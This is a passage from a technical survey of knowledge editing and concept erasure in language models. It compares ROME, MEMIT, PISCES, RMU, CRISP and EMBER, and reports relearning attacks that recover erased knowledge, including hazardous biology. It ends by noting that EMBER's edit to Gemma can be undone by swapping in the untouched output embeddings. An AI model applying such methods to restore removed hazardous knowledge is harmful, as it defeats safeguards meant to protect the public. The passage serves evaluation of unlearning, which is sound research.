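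The located heads had therefore looked special because the first edit worked poorly on other heads. But even an edit to "a single head" can use information from the others. In Wang and Veitch's formula, the chosen heads limit only what the edit writes, while its strength can depend on the outputs of every head in the layer. The experiment also concerns attention and truthfulness, not facts in MLP layers, and its main score combined truthfulness with informativeness. Unlike CounterFact, it did not test similar subjects, whose facts an overly broad edit would wrongly change.

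### Storage and control

An edit can work without changing the weights that normally supply a fact. Suppose layers 16 to 20 together add 5 to the logit of "Seattle". If an edit to layer 6 leads the model to add 8 to the logit of "Paris", the model may well answer "Paris", even though layers 16 to 20 still add 5 to "Seattle". Hase and colleagues say this kind of override is probably why ROME succeeds at so many layers. They think many layers could store a given fact, and some happen to do so. Meng and colleagues had conjectured something similar before the dispute began.

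Causal tracing identifies states that carry enough information to restore an answer. But a state in the residual stream contains what all earlier layers have written, so its position doesn't show which weights supplied the fact. Showing that particular weights store the fact would require removing their contribution and finding that the model can no longer recall it. Even that test can mislead when other layers compensate.

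The location of an edit did matter in the ROME experiments. Edits at tokens other than the last token of the subject also used an optimised value, but they generalised less well or affected more unrelated facts. Hase and colleagues accept that tracing helped to identify the last subject token as important, and that editing there gives better results on average. Locating a fact therefore seems useful for choosing a token and a broad range of layers, but not for choosing the best layer for that fact.

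Wang and Veitch's standard is that a location should at least do better than a random one when each is given the best possible edit. For facts, the comparison should include reworded questions and similar subjects, because an edit at almost any location may be enough to change a single answer.

### Implications that do not follow

A changed fact usually implies other changes. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built a benchmark of about 5,000 edits to test this. In one example, the edit gives the musician Prince a new brother, Nicholas Carminowe. The edited model should then

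- name Prince as a sibling of Nicholas;
- include Nicholas's profession among those of Prince's siblings;
- name Nicholas as a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who was Prince;
- give the same answer for "Prince Roger Nelson";
- still name Tyka Nelson as Prince's sister;
- leave Prince's mother unchanged.

Cohen and colleagues tested three editing methods on five models. The methods usually changed the fact itself but did poorly on most of these criteria. Larger models handled the implications better, and edits to well-known subjects caused more logical errors. Stating the new fact in the prompt, without editing any weights, gave the best results on the benchmark, though it also failed often.

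Niu and colleagues cite a similar comparison by Yao and colleagues (2023), in which edits carried over to rewordings of the fact about 90% of the time but to its implications only about 50%. For instance, a model edited to answer that Watts Humphrey studied at Harvard should also answer that he studied in Boston, not Dublin.

The design of ROME offers a likely explanation. A question about the founder of Paisley Park Records doesn't name Prince, so the edited layer may not receive the key that triggers the edit. If the new fact is in the prompt instead, the attention layers can read it however the question is worded.

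### Answers without help

Most editing studies have tested new facts by teacher forcing. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains that the tester appends the correct answer to the question and runs the model once, so the model predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens. In ordinary use, the model has to continue from its own output, including any mistakes. If it has an 80% chance of getting each token of a three-token answer right, given the correct earlier tokens, teacher forcing gives a score of 80%, but the chance that the model writes the whole answer correctly is only $0.8^3$, or 51%.

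Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, measured the difference with questions from three ordinary question-answering datasets. They edited only answers the model had got wrong, one at a time, and then let it write until it stopped. Another language model judged the result. In each cell below, the first figure is the success rate under the usual test and the second is the rate under the realistic one.

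| Method | Llama-2-7b-chat | Mistral-7b | Llama-3-8b |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME (refined version) | 96% → 59% | 85% → 56% | 99% → 69% |
| MEMIT | 93% → 55% | 85% → 56% | 97% → 65% |
| Fine-tuning | 100% → 61% | 100% → 56% | 100% → 56% |
| WISE | 100% → 22% | 98% → 2% | 91% → 12% |

WISE leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a separate memory. Models edited with it often gave the correct answer and then wrote something false. The usual test missed this because it cut the output off at the length of the correct answer. ROME and MEMIT did much better than WISE, but on two of the three models they did no better than fine-tuning, which doesn't involve locating individual facts.

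### Many edits to the same model

All these figures describe a model with one edit. A company correcting its model would make many, and each new edit can disturb earlier ones. After an edit with key $k_1$, a second ROME edit to the same layer, with key $k_2$, changes the output for $k_1$ by

$$\Lambda_2\,(k_2^\top C^{-1}k_1)$$

ROME computes $C$ once, from ordinary text, so nothing in the formula prevents a second edit from disturbing the first. If each later edit caused an equally large disturbance, 1,000 of them would disturb the first edit about 32 times as much as one does if the disturbances pointed in random directions, and 1,000 times as much if they all pointed the same way.

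*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) measured the damage to GPT-J from editing one fact after another. With both ROME and MEMIT, the model became steadily less accurate on facts about similar subjects. ROME kept inserting new facts with 100% success until the model suddenly collapsed. MEMIT inserted them less reliably, but the model forgot only about a third as many earlier edits as it did with ROME.

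In the realistic test by Yang and colleagues, average success fell to about 10% after 1,000 successive edits. Newer methods delay this collapse, at least in their developers' own tests. *Energy-Regularized Sequential Model Editing on Hyperspheres* (2025) reports results for 15,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, but only 5,000 to Qwen2.5 7B, because beyond that every method left the model worse than it was before editing. In *BetaEdit* (2026), several methods that worked after 300 edits to a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had a success rate of zero after 5,000, although some others still worked.

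*Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) treats free generation as a core measure because methods that make large changes to the weights often score well under teacher forcing but much worse when the model has to write the answer itself.

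## Erasing a whole concept from the weights

ROME and similar methods change one association at a time. To remove uranium from a model that way, someone would have to list every fact about uranium stored in the model and edit each one. Concept erasure is meant to remove the whole subject at once, so that the model can no longer give correct information about it but keeps its other knowledge. A developer might use it to remove a copyrighted character or to stop a children's chatbot from discussing guns.

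### Four measures of an erasure

Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, evaluated erasures in four ways.

- Efficacy: how badly the edited model does on 50 simple questions about the concept. It answers in its own words, and another language model checks the answers.
- Specificity: how well it still answers questions on similar topics, such as *The Lord of the Rings* after the erasure of Harry Potter, and questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.
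- Coherence: how well it follows ordinary instructions and writes fluent text.
- Resistance to relearning: how little of the knowledge returns when someone fine-tunes the model on related text that lacks the test answers.

The last measure matters because a model that fails to answer a question correctly may still have the answer in its weights, and someone with access to those weights could then recover it with a little training.

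### The relearning test

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, gave a strict definition of removal. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization began in 1948 or 1949. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $\theta$ the trained weights and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning. The information is gone only if

$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0$$

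where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Apart from random variation in training, the unlearned weights must be the same as they would have been if the correct year were 1949.

Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack.

1. Collect facts that nobody could guess from one another, and split them into two sets, $T$ and $V$.
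2. Apply the unlearning method to both sets.
3. Fine-tune the unlearned model on $T$.
4. Test it on $V$.

Since $T$ doesn't contain the answers to $V$, any large improvement on $V$ must come from information that was still in the weights.

They used the attack on Llama 3 8B, with 628 questions in $T$ and 157 in $V$. One of the methods they tested was representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), a common standard of comparison. RMU fine-tunes a few layers to scramble the model's activations $h$ on text about the target, while keeping them close to the original activations $h_0$ on other text:

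$$\|h(\text{target text})-c\,u\|^2+\alpha\,\|h(\text{other text})-h_0(\text{other text})\|^2$$

Here $u$ is a fixed random direction, so the method doesn't require finding or naming a concept direction. The scalar $c$ sets how far the activations move along $u$, and $\alpha$ sets the weight on preserving everything else.

RMU and gradient difference both lowered accuracy substantially, but fine-tuning on $T$ brought most of it back. For facts learned in ordinary training, every method had a recovery rate of at least 88%, where

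$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after training on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after training on } T}$$

The questions had four options, so guessing alone keeps this ratio well above zero. If the original model scored 80%, a model that only guessed would score about 25%, which is a recovery rate of 31%. A recovery rate of 88% would then mean regaining 83% of the original's advantage over guessing, which is still most of the knowledge.

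The results differed for facts that the researchers had taught the model themselves, by fine-tuning it on invented people's birth years. After unlearning, the recovery rate was below 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers, but still high for RMU. Benchmarks that use invented facts may therefore make an unlearning method look more durable than it is.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues adapted the test for concept erasure. They took Wikipedia articles and machine-written text about the concept, used two automatic filters to remove sentences that might contain an answer, and fine-tuned the edited model on the rest. They reported its accuracy after this training as a percentage of the original model's accuracy without it, so a score can exceed 100% if the model learns something from the text itself.

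### How PISCES edits value vectors

Their method, PISCES, treats a value vector as a mixture and is meant to remove only the part that concerns the concept. It uses SAEs trained on MLP outputs to separate the parts. The researchers consider these SAEs suitable because MLP outputs are themselves sums of value vectors.

The first stage finds SAE features for the concept. For the culture of Greece, the researchers started with the tokens "Greek", "Greece" and "Athens" and automatically added variants and close neighbours, including the German fragment "griech". They then projected every SAE feature onto the vocabulary and kept those whose top or bottom tokens included more than four from the set. A person read the remaining token lists, which typically took less than a minute. They kept a list of words for "Greek" in several languages, but rejected one that mixed Greece with Italians, Egyptians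 and Tajikistan. They also dropped any feature whose removal clearly lowered the MMLU score.

The second stage is to find the value vectors that contain these features. The SAE approximates value vector $v_i$ as

$$v_i\approx\sum_f z_{if}\,d_f$$

where $d_f$ is the direction of feature $f$ and $z_{if}$ is the amount of it in $v_i$. Let $\hat z_f$ be the largest amount of that feature in any value vector. PISCES selects $v_i$ for editing if, for at least one of the concept's features,

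$$z_{if}\ \ge\ \tau\,\hat z_f$$

The threshold $\tau$, between 0 and 1, controls how many vectors change. With a low value, even vectors with only a trace of the concept change. But the SAE introduces a small error in each vector it rebuilds, so editing too many can damage the model.

The last stage replaces $z_{if}$ with $-\mu\,\hat z_f$ for the features that passed the threshold, and rebuilds the vector from the new amounts. If $F_i$ is the set of those features, the new vector is

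$$\bar v_i=\sum_f z_{if}\,d_f-\sum_{f\in F_i}(z_{if}+\mu\,\hat z_f)\,d_f$$

Suppose three value vectors contain a wizard feature in amounts of 2, 1.2 and 0.6. With $\tau=0.5$ the threshold is 1, so PISCES edits the first two. With $\mu=10$ it sets the feature to −20 in both. Setting $\mu$ to zero would delete the feature, but the researchers tried only values from 4 to 50. Every edit therefore reversed the feature and made it at least four times as strong as in any original vector. When the edited neurons are active, they push the model away from words about wizards rather than just no longer promoting them.

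That push has the wrong sign if the neuron's activation is negative, as it can be in gated models. The researchers therefore ran text about the concept through the model and reversed the edit for each neuron whose activation was more often negative than positive. If a neuron's activation takes both signs on text about the same concept, the edit would still be wrong some of the time.

### Results for eleven concepts

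Gur-Arieh and colleagues erased eleven concepts from the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Five concepts came from the ConceptVectors benchmark, five were sensitive subjects such as guns and cannabis, and the last was Harry Potter. They compared PISCES with RMU, the fact editors MEMIT and AlphaEdit, and ELM, which trains a small adapter to make the model's predictions about a concept resemble those for a harmless alternative. For each concept, they chose each method's settings from 100 options. All figures are percentages of the unedited model's score.

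| Model | Method | Concept | Similar topics | MMLU | Coherence | Concept after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 99.4 | 99.3 | 65.4 |
| | RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 99.3 | 98.7 | 93.2 |
| | ELM | 21.2 | 71.1 | 98.2 | 98.0 | 103.1 |
| | MEMIT | 24.5 | 58.7 | 92.8 | 88.5 | 100.8 |
| | AlphaEdit | 73.6 | 77.2 | 80.7 | 80.9 | 102.3 |
| Gemma | PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 | 98.8 | 51.5 |
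| | RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 | 99.4 | 79.4 |
| | ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 89.3 | 99.3 | 85.4 |
| | MEMIT | 16.1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 49.5 | 52.1 |
| | AlphaEdit | 24.5 | 40.1 | 57.0 | 76.1 | 79.5 |

On Llama, PISCES and RMU were practically tied before relearning, with differences well within the margins of error. During relearning, the model edited with RMU regained nearly all its knowledge, while the one edited with PISCES regained about two thirds, so even PISCES was far from removing the knowledge.

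On Gemma, MEMIT resisted relearning about as well as PISCES, but it halved the model's coherence and destroyed most of its knowledge of similar topics. A model this damaged may answer badly after relearning simply because it answers everything badly, so resistance to relearning means little without the other three measures.

The edited models also failed in different ways. After PISCES erased Harry Potter, the Gemma model named Draco Malfoy's father as Lionel instead of Lucius, in an otherwise normal sentence. After RMU erased it, the model rambled about riddles. After PISCES erased golf, the model answered a question about the hole on a golf course as if it were about the pockets of a pool table. A fluent wrong answer keeps the coherence score high, but a user might prefer an obvious failure.

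### Clean features and the case of uranium

PISCES can erase only the concepts its SAEs have separated from others. To measure how much this mattered, the researchers rated Gemma's features for alignment and coherence. Alignment is whether a feature represented the concept itself or something broader. Coherence is how clearly the feature's tokens expressed a single idea, which is different from the coherence of the model's text. These are some of the results.

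| Concept | Alignment (0 to 1) | Accuracy kept | After relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golf | 1 | 3.8% | 76.9% |
| Harry Potter | 1 | 4.5% | 31.8% |
| Gambling | 1 | 10.0% | 26.6% |
| Baseball | 1 | 13.6% | 77.2% |
| Culture of Greece | 1 | 27.2% | 68.1% |
| Uranium | 0 | 36.8% | 42.1% |
| Pornography | 0 | 40.0% | 53.3% |

The features for uranium had top tokens such as "nuclear", "nuke", "radioactive" and "isotope". They were fairly coherent, but all of them represented nuclear matters in general rather than uranium specifically. Suppressing them strongly enough to remove uranium would presumably have damaged the model's knowledge of reactors and weapons too. The tuning procedure rewarded specificity as well as efficacy, so it may have selected a weaker edit. The results for pornography were slightly worse, and one of its features mixed unrelated things, including caffeine, alcohol and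 fragments of computer code.

Across the eleven concepts, alignment had a correlation of −0.72 with remaining accuracy, but uranium and pornography account for this result. Among the other nine, better alignment was not associated with better erasure, and the model kept over a quarter of its accuracy on Greek culture despite perfect alignment. This evidence supports only the claim that PISCES does badly when the SAE has no feature for the concept.

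Clean features also did not make erasure permanent. Golf and baseball had some of the cleanest features, yet relearning restored about 77% of the original accuracy on both. The features may have covered what the model outputs about golf but not everything it stores. For example, PISCES does not edit the attention layers, and vocabulary projection tends to miss features in the early layers.

Using more features also did more damage to the model's other knowledge. Erasing guns took 17 features, and the model kept only 64.5% of its accuracy on similar topics and 84.9% on MMLU. Across all the concepts, the number of features had a correlation of −0.64 with MMLU scores, which the researchers attribute to accumulated reconstruction errors.

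### Fine-tuning guided by SAE features

Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *CRISP*, also used SAE features to choose what to erase, but left the choice of weight changes to fine-tuning. Their method, CRISP, needs no word lists. It runs two collections of text through the model, one about the target and one about related but harmless subjects, and compares when each SAE feature is active. It first takes the features that are active on many more tokens in the target text. Of these, it keeps the ones whose total activation is also much higher there, as measured by the ratio

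$$\rho_f=\frac{\text{total activation of } f \text{ on target text}}{\text{total activation of } f \text{ on harmless text}}$$

CRISP then trains a low-rank adapter with three terms in its loss. The main term penalises the chosen features when they are active on target text. Another keeps the residual stream close to its original values on the harmless text, and the third does the same on 20 harmless sentences about the target's field, to keep the model fluent there. Unlike PISCES, CRISP can suppress a feature in one context and leave it alone in another. The drawback is that nobody can read off what the adapter changed in any particular value vector.

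Choosing features by their activity also finds some that a person choosing by label would reject. In Gemma, CRISP picked one feature that a public database labels as being about flowers and another that it labels as being about financial crises. The first was also active on text about viral replication, and the second on text about poisoning and terrorism.

Ashuach and colleagues tested CRISP on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity. In Llama-3.1-8B, CRISP reduced accuracy on hazardous biology from 68.3% to 30.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while accuracy on ordinary biology fell from 76.8% to 74.1%. With RMU, accuracy was 34.5% on hazardous biology and 67.8% on ordinary biology. CRISP's advantage was smaller for cybersecurity, where Gemma-2-2B scored only 33.9% before editing, so there was little to remove. On questions about Harry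 Potter, CRISP had the better overall score in Gemma, and RMU did in Llama.

Fluency was a weakness for all the methods. Llama's fluency score on biology prompts was 1.24 out of 2 before the edit, 0.77 after CRISP and 0.56 after RMU. Ashuach and colleagues did not run a relearning test, and they list robustness against attempts to extract the knowledge as an open problem.

### Removing concepts from the token embeddings

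PISCES changes only MLP weights, but information about a concept first enters the model through the embeddings of its input tokens. If the embedding of "Hogwarts" still carries information about Harry Potter, the rest of the model can relearn the concept from it. Suslik and colleagues developed EMBER to remove that information from the embeddings, usually alongside an edit to the MLP layers.

They collect 300 sentences about the concept and 300 unrelated ones from Wikipedia, and put the embeddings of all the tokens that occur in them into a matrix $E$, with one row for each token. They then approximate its transpose as a product:

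$$E^\top\approx ZY, \qquad e_t=\sum_i Y_{it}\,z_i+\varepsilon_t$$

Each column $z_i$ of $Z$ is a direction that several tokens share, $Y_{it}$ is the amount of $z_i$ in token $t$, and $\varepsilon_t$ is the approximation error. The procedure resembles SNMF, but it allows negative amounts and keeps only the largest 1% for each direction, so each direction is shared by a small group of tokens such as "Hogwarts", "Dumbledore" and "Voldemort".

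EMBER keeps a direction if its average weight is at least twice as large on tokens found only in the concept's sentences as on tokens found only in the unrelated ones. A language model then describes the direction from its tokens, without knowing the target. Only afterwards does it judge whether the description fits the concept, because a model that knew the target was Harry Potter might connect any list containing "magic" with it. On average, two or three directions per concept survive. With $F$ as the set of survivors, the edit is

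$$e_t\ \leftarrow\ e_t-\delta\sum_{i\in F}Y_{it}\,z_i$$

It applies only to tokens that appear in the concept's sentences but not in the unrelated ones. That was at most 86 tokens in Gemma and 174 in Llama, or 0.14% of the vocabulary.

With $\delta=1$, the edit subtracts exactly the part the factorisation assigned to the concept. Suslik and colleagues tried values up to 200, and in Gemma efficacy rose quickly until $\delta$ was about 50. If the concept's part made up a tenth of an embedding's length, $\delta=50$ would subtract a vector five times as long as the whole embedding. So EMBER, like PISCES, often goes far beyond deleting the concept's part.

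The direction of the edit still matters. In Llama, EMBER on its own lowered multiple-choice accuracy on 18 concepts from 84.4% to 45.8%, while noise added to the same tokens, with its strength tuned in a similar way, lowered it only to 76.9%. The drop in accuracy doesn't prove that the embeddings stored the missing facts, because a model that no longer recognises "Hogwarts" in a question can't answer it, wherever its knowledge about Hogwarts is stored.

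The side effects mostly affected words that belong to the concept. After Harry Potter was erased, Gemma could still describe Prince Harry. After Valentine's Day was erased, Llama described the scent of a rose normally, but it explained "romance" as a style of music and repeated itself in a loop when asked for a romantic film.

### EMBER combined with other methods

Suslik and colleagues added EMBER to RMU, to CRISP and to a new MLP edit based on SNMF. For each group of neurons that SNMF finds for the concept, the new edit computes one direction that the group reads and one that it writes, then subtracts these directions from the neurons' input and output weights. Editing the input weights alone erased more than editing the output weights alone, but the researchers edited both because the value vectors would otherwise still have held the concept.

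In the relearning test, each model was fine-tuned on text that didn't contain the answers to the test questions, then given those questions in multiple-choice form. The figures are accuracies not adjusted for chance, so guessing gives 25%.

| Method | Gemma after relearning | Llama after relearning |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 56% | 70% |
| RMU + EMBER | 47% | 47% |
| CRISP | 55% | 76% |
| CRISP + EMBER | 42% | 52% |
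| SNMF edit + EMBER | about 44% | 35% |

On Llama, the full combination halved the accuracy that relearning recovered, to 35%. The unedited model scored 84.4%, so relearning recovered about 17% of its advantage over guessing, compared with 76% for RMU and 86% for CRISP. On Gemma, the combination did no better than CRISP with EMBER. The Llama result may also somewhat overstate the benefit. When the researchers repeated the procedure five times on five of the concepts, accuracy averaged 41%, only four points below RMU with EMBER.

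These figures aren't directly comparable to the 65.4% that PISCES scored on Llama, which is a share of the original accuracy on open questions. The study shares two authors with PISCES but none with CRISP, so it is an outside test of CRISP, though by researchers with a rival method. In that test, CRISP's erasures didn't last much better than RMU's.

### Multiple-choice and open questions

An erasure can look complete when tested with one kind of question and poor when tested with another. The table gives accuracy on the 18 concepts before relearning. Each method was tuned on multiple-choice questions.

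| Method | Gemma, multiple choice | Gemma, open | Llama, multiple choice | Llama, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 73.3% | 52.3% | 84.4% | 67.1% |
| RMU | 43.4% | 7.3% | 22.8% | 4.2% |
| RMU + EMBER | 29.9% | 12.0% | 22.2% | 8.1% |
| CRISP | 32.9% | 2.1% | 36.9% | 4.8% |
| CRISP + EMBER | 29.2% | 10.1% | 26.9% | 10.8% |
| SNMF edit + EMBER | 37.7% | 9.7% | 29.1% | 6.7% |

After RMU, Gemma could still identify many answers in multiple-choice questions that it no longer produced in response to open questions. If tested only on open questions, it would seem to have lost almost all its knowledge.

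Adding EMBER to RMU or CRISP improved erasure on multiple-choice questions but worsened it on open ones, where accuracy rose. This is likely because EMBER did part of the erasing, so the tuning could choose a gentler edit to the MLP layers. Accuracy on open questions about similar topics fits this explanation. In Gemma it was 81.9% before any edit, 41.9% after CRISP, and 69.1% after CRISP with EMBER. CRISP alone had suppressed the model's answers about the target partly by suppressing its answers about similar topics.

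The contrast was sharpest for PISCES, which Suslik and colleagues tested on eight concepts. It reduced accuracy on open questions to 6.5% in Gemma and 5.3% in Llama, but accuracy on multiple-choice questions only to 60.5% and 51.5%. Gemma kept 72% of its original multiple-choice accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing, and Llama kept 43%. Barez and colleagues report that PISCES reduces accuracy to near-chance levels, but this is true only of the open questions.

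PISCES also did somewhat worse in this study than in its original one. Even when it was tuned on open questions, Gemma kept about 23% of its accuracy on the eight concepts, compared with about 16% on the same concepts in the original study. The two studies used different judges and settings, so a gap of this size isn't alarming.

Tuning on multiple-choice questions also worked for open ones, but the reverse usually failed. When Suslik and colleagues tuned CRISP on open questions instead, Llama's multiple-choice accuracy on the eight concepts rose from 38% to 61%. RMU was the exception, with accuracy staying at about 24%.

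Other work has found the same dependence with different methods. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) tested the removal of knowledge about 200 well-known people and found that facts unlearned in one form often survived in others. The order of difficulty among question formats isn't fixed, however. In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026), forgetting was greatest on true-or-false questions and smaller on multiple-choice and fill-in-the-blank questions. It also dropped sharply on questions that the unlearning had not used.

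Whether a concept seems to have been erased can depend even on how multiple-choice answers are scored. A tester can take the answer letter with the highest probability or compare the probabilities of the answers' full text. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) found that fine-tuning restored the original accuracy under the first method but not the second. Some of what looks like relearned knowledge may therefore be a recovered ability to pick letters.

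### What fine-tuning can and cannot reveal

A good unlearning score before relearning is a poor guide to the score afterwards. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), fine-tuning restored the most knowledge after the methods that had seemed to erase the most. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) tested variants of RMU that push activations towards chosen directions, such as one for truthfulness, instead of a random one. Fine-tuning on a handful of examples brought the forgotten knowledge back, and examples from biology also restored knowledge of cybersecurity. Biology examples can't have taught the model about cybersecurity, so the unlearning must have hidden both subjects in a similar way.

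But a rise in accuracy doesn't always mean that hidden knowledge has returned. Unlearning had damaged one model in the TRIAGE study so badly that its general accuracy was 26%, about the level of guessing. Fine-tuning on the target subject raised its accuracy on that subject by 17 points, but it also raised general accuracy to 55%, so it had mostly repaired a broken model. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) found that even training on unrelated material could bring back an erased concept, largely by moving the weights back along the path of the original edit.

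The size of the rise can also mislead, because a method that erases little leaves little to recover, and so will seem resistant if the only measure is the difference between the scores before and after relearning. By that measure, uranium was PISCES's most durable erasure in Gemma, with a rise of five points, but only because the edit had left so much in place. To avoid this problem, *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) compares methods at points where they have erased the same amount.

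A low score after relearning doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. Deeb and Roger note that their attack could fail if a method hid each fact in a different part of the model. The result also depends on how hard the attacker tries. They trained with six learning rates and kept the best result. With a wider search, they recovered knowledge from a model that other researchers had hardened against fine-tuning.

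Suslik and colleagues used a single learning rate and two passes through the text. They checked that recovery had levelled off by then for RMU and CRISP, but an embedding that EMBER has pushed far from its starting point might need larger steps to return. Anyone with Gemma's weights could also get around the edit without training. Gemma's input and output embeddings start out identical and EMBER changes only the input copy, so they could replace the edited input matrix with the untouched output matrix.
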